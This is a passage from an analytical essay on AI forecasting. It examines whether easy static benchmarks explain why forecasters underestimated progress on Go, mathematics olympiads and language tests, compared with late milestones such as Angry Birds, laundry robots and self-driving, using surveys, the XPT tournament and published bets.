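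But the leading entrants were small projects. BamBirds, from the University of Bamberg, has won the main competition three times. Its developers write in *AI Birds* (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023) that much of the work came from student projects and theses. The program turns a screenshot into statements such as "this ice block supports that stone", then applies handwritten rules to find promising shots.

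Wolter and colleagues give several reasons why the game is hard for programs:

- **Hidden physics.** The program does not know how heavy or slippery the blocks are, and a small error in its estimate can completely change how a large structure collapses.
- **Planning ahead.** Some levels require an apparently wasted shot. In one, the first bird can knock down only one of two pillars, which makes the level unsolvable, so the player has to fire it somewhere harmless and save the pillars for the second bird.
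- **Slow practice.** The official game runs in a web browser at normal speed, and a level can take two or three minutes.

The last of these matters most for machine learning. At two minutes per level, playing a million levels on one copy of the game would take almost four years. DQ-Birds, the best learning-based entrant, trained on about 115,000 game situations, while AlphaGo had trained on tens of millions of positions. DQ-Birds solved three of eight levels in its last appearance.

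Grace (2020) noted in *Atari early* that the Angry Birds milestone was still unmet in April 2020, although the contest's website had cited her survey as pressure to do better. A commenter guessed that no major laboratory with enough computing power had tried, and wondered whether one of DeepMind's game-playing systems would beat people if applied to the game. A rich laboratory could have run thousands of copies of the game at once, or trained on the open-source version, which can generate unlimited levels.

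Grace's main subject was one of those systems, Agent57, which had just beaten a human baseline on all 57 Atari games in a standard set. She thought this probably met a survey milestone with a median date of 2026, though Levermore and Alexander later counted it as unmet. The Atari project, which had a major laboratory behind it, was arguably six years early, while the Angry Birds project, which didn't, was late. This may suggest that a laboratory's backing matters, but the tests also differed. Agent57 could practise on the same games that DeepMind used to score it, and its human opponent was a professional tester with about two hours' practice, who is easier to beat than the best Angry Birds player.

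Wolter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were "pessimistic that an agent will come close to human performance in the near future". They know the game as well as anyone, but they were also arguing for their own approach, in which many reasoning modules interact. The learning-based programs they cite as failures were built by small teams with little data, so those failures are weak evidence of what a large laboratory could have done.

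General-purpose models had trouble with this kind of task too. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models on six physics games and simulators, including 34 Angry Birds levels. In Angry Birds, the models saw a screenshot and replied with a launch angle and power. Across all six environments, even the best models struggled to turn what they knew about physics into precise actions. However, none had been trained specifically for these tasks, and all 17 are now well over a year old.

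It is less certain that the 2016 forecast was wrong, because the survey was only about when the task would be feasible. If the commenter was right, Angry Birds may have become feasible around 2020 without anyone proving it. The same doubt doesn't apply to the Metaculus forecast for 2017, which was about a match that took place.

### Laundry, Lego and a 5-kilometre race

The survey also asked about three tasks that need a robot. The table gives the forecast dates for a 50% chance of achieving each one. Grace and colleagues calculated the dates in the third column by combining both forms of the question, and the last column comes from Alexander.

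| Task and standard | 2016 survey, plain median | 2016 survey, both forms combined | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | End of 2021 | Early 2022 | 2027 |
| Assemble any Lego set from its pieces and instructions, without specialised robot hardware | 2026 | Late 2024 | 2027 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2026 | Early 2028 | 2032 |

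Levermore judged all three unmet in February 2023. Laundry was then about a year past its forecast date, and the other two had not reached theirs. The laundry forecast had moved more than five years later in the six years between the surveys, so researchers expected almost as long a wait in the second survey as in the first. They also disagreed widely. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave a median chance of 55% that the task would be achieved within ten years, but a quarter said 27% or less and a quarter said 90% or more.

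The wording makes these milestones harder than they sound. A robot filmed folding shirts would not meet the laundry standard unless it also kept pace with a shop employee, and assembling one Lego set would not show that a robot can assemble any set. The race, however, requires only one win over the fastest runners. Its two 2016 dates fall on either side of the end of 2026, so if no robot has won by then, the milestone will be late by one calculation but not by the other.

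The survey's respondents did not expect AI to outperform truck drivers until 2027, so this forecast also cannot yet count as a miss. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 2026, and those who had studied in Europe gave 2029. Self-driving vehicles do have a reputation for arriving late, and people who promised them sooner were wrong.

### What the late cases have in common

A milestone can evidently come late when there is no benchmark to exploit. Chess, StarCraft II and Angry Birds all had clear rules for winning, and in the first two, programs faced opponents who were trying to beat them. Forecasters therefore have no reason to expect a milestone early just because its test is hard to cheat.

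The need for physical action explains only some of the delays. Folding laundry requires it, but chess and StarCraft do not, and Angry Birds only simulates physics. Slow or costly practice explains more of the delays. A robot has to practise on real clothes or in a simulation where clothes behave realistically, and the Angry Birds entrants had to wait for each structure to finish collapsing. StarCraft is an exception, since AlphaStar could practise against itself.

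Demands for reliability can also delay a milestone by years. A robot that folds 9% of shirts is useless, whereas a system that solves 9% of open math problems is a historic success because a mathematician needs only one correct proof. Two of the milestones in Matthew Barnett's bet, unloading a dishwasher and driving below a stated error rate, required reliability. If the limit were one serious mistake per 100,000 miles, a developer would need about 300,000 faultless miles to be 95% confident of meeting it, because a car that made mistakes at exactly that rate would still have a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

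Lack of effort is the most plausible explanation for the delay in Angry Birds and part of the explanation for StarCraft, where DeepMind stopped before staging a match against the best players under its tighter rules. Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone therefore partly means forecasting whether a strong team will want to pursue it. Cautious forecasts for Go were wrong because DeepMind took on the game, and optimistic forecasts for Angry Birds may have been wrong because no comparable team did.

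## The same forecasters on static tests and on other milestones

The forecasts for Go, protein structures, olympiads and open problems came mostly from different people, so one milestone may have surprised its forecasters more than another because they were less skilled. Comparing one group's errors on static tests and on other milestones removes that difference in skill. If flaws in the static tests caused the surprises, high scores on those tests should have surprised the group more than other successes did.

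### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best record of this kind comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for well-argued reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

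By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Three were about static test sets: MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the IMO, which has new problems each year. The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. "Experts" here means the AI specialists.

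| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise in bits | Experts' probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Average of the three tests | | 3.2 | | 1.8 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |

The surprise is −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the probability the group gave to what happened. An event forecast at 50% carries one bit of surprise, an event forecast at 25% carries two, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Bits suit these forecasts better than the Brier score, which rises only from 0.82 to 0.95 when the forecast falls from 9.3% to 2.3%.

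The gold medal surprised both groups more than the test scores did, by 2.3 bits for the superforecasters and 1.7 bits for the experts. If easy benchmarks explained the surprise, the test scores would have surprised both groups more than the medal did.

### How much depends on one exam

The IMO figure comes from a single contest. The best systems scored exactly the mark needed for gold in 2025. If they had scored one point less, there would have been no gold by 2025, the superforecasters' surprise would have been 0.03 bits instead of 5.4, and the comparison in the table would have reversed. Full marks in 2026 show that the ability was coming anyway.

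Chance could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and *p* is the probability they gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. Then *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the surprise has a mean and standard deviation of 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits. For such a forecaster, one result would be at least 2.3 bits more surprising than the average of three others about 9% of the time. This calculation treats the three tests as independent, but the same advances in language models raised all three scores.

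By the same measure, the test scores surprised the experts by 1.8 bits, only slightly more than a calibrated forecaster would expect. The superforecasters' surprise was 3.2 bits, more than twice the expected amount.

Participants also forecast different kinds of quantities, a score for each test and a year for the IMO. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they answered questions about quantities by giving five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. If the IMO question worked this way, a probability of 2.3% is below the lowest percentile they gave and depends on how the analysts extended the curve. At 5%, the surprise would be 4.3 bits, still more than for any of the tests.

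News about MATH may explain part of the gap. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% at the end of June 2022, just as the tournament started. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, so many of them had probably missed the result. They raised their forecasts later, and one participant cited Minerva's result as a warning not to underestimate future progress. There was no similar jump in olympiad results to prompt them to rethink their IMO forecasts before the tournament closed in October.

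The expert figures may also rest on very few people. Hadshar reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about the arrival of advanced AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If similar numbers answered the questions in the table, one or two specialists could have noticeably shifted the experts' probabilities.

### What else the tournament's forecasters got wrong

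The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes for 2024 and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

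These errors have nothing to do with test sets, and the carbon-capture error is proportionally huge. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were closer on climate technology and further off on AI. Their greater surprise at all four AI outcomes therefore probably reflects a general caution about change rather than something about MATH or MMLU that only experts could see.

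Such caution usually works. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat the two simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, whereas AI test scores changed quickly.

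The tournament also had questions about the resources that go into AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the amount of computation a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and that their forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong. A model can't change these figures by memorising test answers, so these misses also count against the idea that tests were the main problem.

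### Steinhardt's contest

The forecasters whom Jacob Steinhardt's group commissioned in August 2021 each predicted the best scores on four static test sets for June 2022 and the three following years. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool. The tests were MATH; MMLU; Something Something v2, in which a program identifies actions in short videos; and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, in which a program classifies small photographs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it.

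For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the tails of their forecasts. They also predicted 73.0% on the video test and 70.4% on the altered photographs. Progress was only slightly faster than expected on the video test and somewhat slower than expected on the photographs.

This record fits the easy-benchmark explanation better than the tournament does. AI fell short of the forecast only on the test with a built-in attacker, which looks for weaknesses much as the programs that beat KataGo did. But the error was small, and the result stayed within the range the forecasters thought plausible. The video test was also a static test set, and its result was no great surprise.

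The MATH result also depended on timing, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the best earlier score of about 7% would have counted, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

Lack of effort does not explain the miss. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster who took part in the contest, thought such a high score even less likely than the crowd did. He later said that the contest's software had limited how wide a range he could enter, but that even without that limit, the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile.

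The second year is more informative because the tests stayed the same while the forecasts changed. In the summer of 2022, Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and a new round of contest forecasters predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, which turned out to be 69.6% and 86.4%. All three predicted the MATH score well. The MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and within the Metaculus crowd's range, but far outside the range of the contest forecasters, whose median was about 72.5%.

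Any flaw in MMLU was the same for all three groups, so it cannot explain why only one missed badly. Steinhardt knew these tests unusually well, but the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The scores alone don't show what caused the improvement on MATH. Forecasters may have learned from Minerva that the test was easier than it looked, as Barnett did, or they may have learned that language models were improving faster than they had thought.

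### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in April 2022 to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a bet on 2030, with the other side risking $3 for every $1 of theirs. One person accepted the first bet for $500, and another accepted the second, risking $1,500 against $500.

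The table gives the likely position on 1 January 2026.

| Event | How people would judge it | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% in every MMLU subject | Static test set | Unclear: GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but the bet counts each subject separately |
| A training run using 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Estimate of resources | Unclear: the cost condition depends on figures that companies seldom publish |
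| Above 90% on MATH without a calculator | Static test set | Almost certainly met: GPT-5 averaged 91% on harder contests in 2025 |
| Above 80% on the hardest APPS problems, with one try each | Static test set | Unclear: developers were mostly reporting other programming tests |
| Gold medal at the IMO | Fresh problems | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | Demonstration with error rates | Apparently not met |
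| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Report from Tesla | Apparently not met |

Two events were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose their bet, and the MATH and IMO results meet that threshold even if every doubtful case is decided in their favor. Both had conceded well before the IMO result, Barnett in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

The bet is weak evidence about any one item because they gave no separate probabilities. If the seven events were independent and equally likely, an even chance that at most one would happen implies a chance of about 23% for each. Someone could therefore accept even odds without being very confident that any particular event would not happen. Barnett later said that he had never been very confident of winning, and that he expected to lose the 2030 bet.

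In his own account of his mistakes, Barnett blamed the tests for three of them: MATH, APPS and MMLU, where random guessing already earns 25%. Another forum user disagreed about MMLU, because ordinary human raters had scored only about 35% on it and GPT-3 about 45%. For the training run, Barnett had ignored the trend in computing use, which was doubling every six months. Three and a half more years at that pace would have been enough for him to lose. For driving, he had not worked out how far people typically drive without a serious error. He still thought he had been right about the dishes. Barnett did most to popularise the easy-benchmark explanation for MATH, but he applied it to only half of the six predictions he regretted.

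The person whose warning about AI prompted the bet expected something close to this pattern. They thought a dangerous system might be able to solve mathematics problems while still unable to drive or handle objects, because those tasks need an extremely good model of the visual world.

### The two AI Impacts surveys

The respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey did fairly well overall. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their median forecasts, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. To test whether the dates were generally too early or too late, he multiplied every wait by 1.5, which worsened the score to about 0.27, and then divided every wait by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score was 0.31, so the respondents also had some idea which tasks would come first.

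The results are less even when the tasks are sorted by type. The table uses the dates Alexander lists for the 2016 and 2022 surveys, as of 2023. The 2016 columns omit half of the 32 tasks because AI had not done them and their forecast dates had not yet passed.

| Type of task | 2016 survey: four or five years early | 2016 survey: within a year | 2016 survey: overdue | 2022 survey: early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
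| Language, images, speech and programming | 6 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Playing games | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Robots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table omits the two mathematics tasks, publishable theorems and the Putnam, because they came later. On a generous reading, the 2016 survey's forecasts for these tasks were by far its largest errors.

Weak grading could have affected these results even without a static test set. The rules of a game decide who has won, and the game tasks were on time or late. Many of the early successes depended on someone's opinion, such as giving good answers to questions that have no definite answer. A lenient judge could declare such a task done too soon. However, Levermore and Alexander graded the list separately and disagreed on only one task, the high-school essay, which Alexander graded later. Strict marking also did not delay the mathematics tasks, and a computer can check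 whether a sorting program works.

The 2022 survey's forecasts were much worse. Nine tasks came early and none came late, and eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. According to Alexander, the respondents gave each of those eight less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Each was therefore a surprise of at least 3.3 bits, slightly more than the superforecasters' average for the three test sets in the same year. The count may be too low, because Alexander treated two more tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as already done when he graded the 2016 survey.

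Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, so the respondents got those wrong partly because they hadn't followed the news. Judges decided that ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey closed, met five others. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to do the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

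### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest about what would happen by the end of the year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results.

The questions had different units, so the last column of the table divides the actual change by the change the median respondent expected. A figure of 100% means the median forecast was exactly right, and a higher figure means more changed than expected. Where OpenAI's o3 model had raised a score just before or during the survey, the table starts from the higher score.

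| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where experts score 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
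| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The respondents were far more accurate on the first five measures, which are fixed tests, than on the last two. Under the easy-benchmark explanation, we would expect the reverse. Revenue does not depend on an answer key, yet it grew more than twice as much as the respondents expected.

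Part of that error came from the starting figure, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have meant about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. Revenue grew 4.8 times, faster than even these unusually optimistic respondents expected.

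The largest error on a test was for Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had not extended the trends on existing tests, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. This error, too, was not about what AI could do with leaked answers. On RE-Bench, a few people predicted scores above the highest possible average of about 1.82, so, like Barnett with MATH, they had probably not looked closely at the test.

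The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The last forecast was the worst, at 1.7 bits, mainly because respondents doubted that models would be much help to people without expertise. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so respondents were also forecasting its decisions.

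### Where the records agree and where they clash

The contest's 2021 forecasters, both groups in the tournament, Barnett and Besiroglu, and the respondents to the 2022 survey all underestimated progress in language or mathematics. They did so whether answers were scored against a stored key, by olympiad marking or by human judgement. The more accurate forecasts came from people who had just seen a large jump in performance, such as Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd after Minerva, and the AI Digest respondents after o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

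The evidence is mixed on whether static tests cause larger forecasting errors. In the tournament and the AI Digest survey, the largest misses were not on static tests. In Steinhardt's contest, the large misses were on two ordinary tests, while the result on the test with an attacker was slightly below the forecast. In the 2016 survey, milestones in games and robotics came later than forecast, although none involved a static test.

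The type of task explains these results better than how people judged success. Language and mathematics milestones came earlier than forecast under nearly every form of judging, while physical tasks and resistance to attack came later, and games were mixed. However, the two factors overlap in these records. No group forecast a static test of robot skills or a contest in which opponents try to defeat a language model, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

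AI may also be hard to forecast in any format. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasters beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points over all the questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. Some of the AI questions were about company decisions, such as whether Google would offer outside developers access to a language model by a certain date. Nobody matched the AI questions with the rest for difficulty, so they may just have been harder.

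### What a properly designed comparison would need

A proper comparison would use pairs of milestones that measure the same ability, one on a static test and one on new tasks. For programming, the pair could be a score on an old set of problems and a rank in a contest held after the forecast. For Angry Birds, it could be scores on known and new levels. Both milestones would need about the same starting performance and the same deadline, since a forecast for next year is easier than one for 2035.

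The organisers would have to fix the list in advance and score every item, including those AI failed to reach. All four AI outcomes in the tournament's comparison were successes, so a forecaster who was far too optimistic about everything would score very well on them. The organisers should also ask for the probability of each outcome directly, rather than read a figure such as 2.3% off the end of a curve.

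The organisers would need about 17 independent milestones of each kind for an average difference of one bit to be twice its standard error, if the surprise on each milestone has a standard deviation of 1.44 bits, as for the calibrated forecaster above. A dozen tests of the same language models would not count as a dozen independent results, so the list would need to cover subjects that can advance separately, such as robotics, biology and mathematics.

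The organisers could also test Barnett's explanation by showing a random half of the forecasters a sample of questions from each static test. If people underestimate progress because they have not noticed how easy a test is, those who read the questions should give higher and more accurate forecasts. If both halves make the same error, they are misjudging AI's progress rather than the test. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that would suit this experiment, since its organisers survey the same experts repeatedly and already collect the reasons for their forecasts.

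## Other explanations for the early arrivals

Easy benchmarks cannot explain why AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol or why AlphaFold 2 matched unpublished measurements. Perhaps these tasks needed less intelligence than people thought, or a company suddenly put far more people and computers to work on them. The tasks may also have given the systems unusually clear feedback, or the forecasters may have had bad forecasting habits. These explanations can all be true at once, but each implies a different pattern of early and late milestones, so the record of when milestones arrived can partly distinguish them.

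### Did the milestone need general intelligence?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that events had thoroughly disproved this. Deep Blue lost that match but could already beat almost anyone else, even though it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one.

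Hofstadter responded by lowering his opinion of chess. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in a February 1996 New York Times article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. He thought music and literature were different because they required a soul.

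In 1996 Hofstadter had treated a chess program's success as a fact about chess, but by 2023 he saw it as an early sign of what machines could do. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces a June 2023 interview in which he said his core beliefs were collapsing. He listed Deep Blue's win among the events that had shaken them, followed by Go, translation and poetry.

After AI reaches a milestone, people can therefore always explain it by saying that the task was easier than it had seemed. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, concedes that it was natural to assume chess needed general intelligence when people were the only known chess players, and that only a working program could show otherwise. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that looking at the finished proof may be the best way to judge a problem's difficulty, but that this leads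 people to move the goalposts.

The explanation becomes testable when someone says in advance which tasks are easy and why. In the 1996 article, the philosopher John Searle called chess trivial because both players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move, unlike football or war. If hidden information were the main obstacle, AI should have taken much longer to succeed at poker and Stratego than it did. *The AI Progress Paradox* argued instead that language models were succeeding at tasks a qualified person could do in a few minutes, without background knowledge or revision, and saw no reason to expect the same success soon in long creative work. That limit has not held in mathematics, since Olympiad problems take strong students about an hour and a half each, and the Riemann proof took 41 days even with Claude's help.

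Litt's interview offers a better test, which mathematicians can still carry out. He presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need objects and theories that did not yet exist. He put the chance of a proof within ten years at about 15%, and predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously in that time. His signs of real research ability included a new and interesting definition, a new technique and the building of a theory. If Alpöge and Claude's argument contains none of these, the hypothesis was easier than it looked, in a sense Litt specified beforehand.

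The early indications are mixed. Litt expected a proof to resemble the one André Weil found for an analogous statement about curves. The actual proof derives from Stepanov's work on a simpler analogue, so part of the approach was already known. But Alpöge says the proof took far more mathematics than he had imagined.

Another test of the easier-task explanation is whether the successful system can do anything else. Deep Blue and AlphaGo could only play their games, and AlphaFold 2 could only predict structures, which fits the explanation. The 2025 olympiad result fits it less well, because OpenAI used a general-purpose language model.

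The explanation doesn't account well for late milestones, since nobody thinks that Angry Birds takes more general intelligence than Go. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that self-driving was harder than it looked because each solved problem exposed another. Developers had to get cars safely onto the road before they could discover that people would put traffic cones on the bonnets to confuse the cars, or that a car would drive into wet concrete. This is plausible for driving, but judging a task's difficulty only by whether AI achieved it early or late doesn't explain the timing.

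### How much did effort and computing power grow?

If extra effort causes early arrivals, progress should jump when a well-funded team takes up a problem, and that team's system should be far ahead of everyone else's. Problems that no such team takes up should be solved late. The table compares chess and Go before and after a large company became involved or increased its effort.

| | Earlier program | Program that reached the milestone |
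|---|---|---|
| Chess, team | Deep Thought: Feng-Hsiung Hsu designed it as a graduate student in the mid-1980s | Deep Blue: a team at IBM |
| Chess, speed | Deep Blue in 1996: 100 million positions per second, lost 4–2 | Deep Blue in 1997: 200 million positions per second, won |
| Go, team | Crazy Stone: Rémi Coulom | AlphaGo: 20 authors on DeepMind's paper |
| Go, hardware during play | Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tests: 32 ordinary processors | AlphaGo against Fan Hui: 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors |

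The chess details come from Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Science Musings (1996) and an essay by Kasparov in The New York Review of Books. The Go hardware figures come from DeepMind's AlphaGo paper. Spending is harder to compare, because companies rarely publish budgets for such projects and nobody has estimated the value of one programmer's spare-time work.

Speed alone probably didn't turn Deep Blue's defeat into a win. With about six effective choices per turn, a program that searches twice as many positions can look only about 0.4 turns further ahead. The IBM team also had another year to improve the program. In 1996 Davis guessed that a little more speed, some fine-tuning and one or two better search methods might be enough, and he was proved right about a year later.

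Hardware during play was not decisive in Go either. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo lost only one of about 500 games against other programs. The large version had 22 times as many GPUs but won only 77% of its games against the small one. Computing power mattered more in training. Just teaching the policy network to imitate people took weeks on 50 GPUs and would have taken years on one, which is too slow for a lone programmer to try many designs.

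Brundage thought forecasters should have expected the jump in Go once a large company started working on the game. Protein structure prediction had a similar jump, although DeepMind said training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of only 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks. Other institutions could have assembled that much hardware, so the size and skill of the team probably mattered more than the hardware.

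Many open mathematical problems also fit the effort explanation. Litt said that perhaps ten people understand the words in the statement of a typical specialised problem, so some problems may not be very difficult but have had little attention. He was confident that the US government could buy a solution to one open question, about a symmetry structure called M23, with a substantial share of the roughly $200 million it spends on mathematics each year. An AI system that can spend a few hours on each of 4,000 problems can give them that attention at low cost. This helps explain OpenAI's several hundred October results, but not the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had already given plenty of attention.

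Heavy effort hasn't always been enough, though. Self-driving cars were still behind schedule in 2023 after companies had spent billions of dollars racing to develop them, and AlphaStar did not beat the best StarCraft II players despite coming from the same company as AlphaGo. The Stratego program Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Spending may be most useful for finding a method that works, which others can often then repeat for much less.

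### Milestones that are hard to fake and easy to train for

A system can learn quickly if each attempt ends in a clear success or failure. AlphaGo and Libratus got a result from every game they played against themselves. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured protein structures, so the training procedure could calculate how far each predicted shape was from the real one. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without anyone having to read it.

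Some features that make a milestone hard to fake also make the task easier for machine learning. The rules that decide a match between a program and a champion can also decide millions of practice games. CASP's organisers judge predictions against new measurements, and developers train on older measurements of the same kind. Choosing milestones that nobody can cheat on therefore tends to favour tasks that suit machine learning.

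Because of this selection, the early arrivals in Go, biology and mathematics only weakly support the prediction that abilities without a clear test will also arrive early. They are still good evidence that forecasters can be surprised without an exploitable benchmark.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that such a gap already exists and is growing. Most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those. When their research group had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

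Ten days later, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published similar findings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article attributes the gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training. That method is hard to apply if success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a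 new line of research.

Both sets of results are evidence of a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Open-ended tasks also tend to be long, so the models may be failing because of length rather than a lack of feedback. Litt considered length the biggest obstacle. At the time of his interview, no model could do a task that takes a person six months, and he didn't think mathematics was special in this way. The Riemann proof is some evidence against his view, because it was extremely long but a program could check it. However, an expert guided that work, so it doesn't show that a model could manage a project that long alone.

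The feedback explanation explains some late milestones well. Practice was slow for the Angry Birds programs and is slow for laundry robots. Chess, where results have always been clear, fits only with the qualification that programs could not learn strong play from those results until decades after Simon made his forecast. StarCraft II is a more serious exception, because AlphaStar could play against itself and still fell short.

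Some early arrivals don't fit either. ChatGPT met several milestones from the 2022 AI Impacts survey years ahead of the forecast, including giving good answers to questions with no definite answer. At the 2025 olympiad, the models wrote their proofs in ordinary English, which no program could check, although DeepMind had also trained its model on theorem-proving data. Clear feedback seems to help a great deal, but AI can evidently improve quickly without a perfect way to check its answers.

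### Forecasters who name the same distance every time

Forecasting habits could produce errors whatever the task. For example, forecasters may choose a comfortable number of years rather than a specific date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a study by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015. A clear cluster put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Litt joked about his own five-year forecast that in this tradition, five years means soon and anything longer could mean never.

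Survey results are less clear-cut. The table lists the year by which the median or combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of reaching a broad human level.

| Survey | Year for a 50% chance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 2040 | About 27 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

The first row comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). If respondents habitually predicted a fixed number of years ahead, the distance would be the same each time, but it grew and then shrank. Wording explains part of the variation, because Müller and Bostrom asked about most human professions while AI Impacts asked about every task. Zhang and colleagues also found a shift to later dates in a review of 19 surveys, with most combined estimates moving from 2035–2050 to 2040–2070 after 2016. The 2023 survey's estimate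 of 24 years falls within the old range of 15 to 25, but respondents may have been reacting to recent progress.

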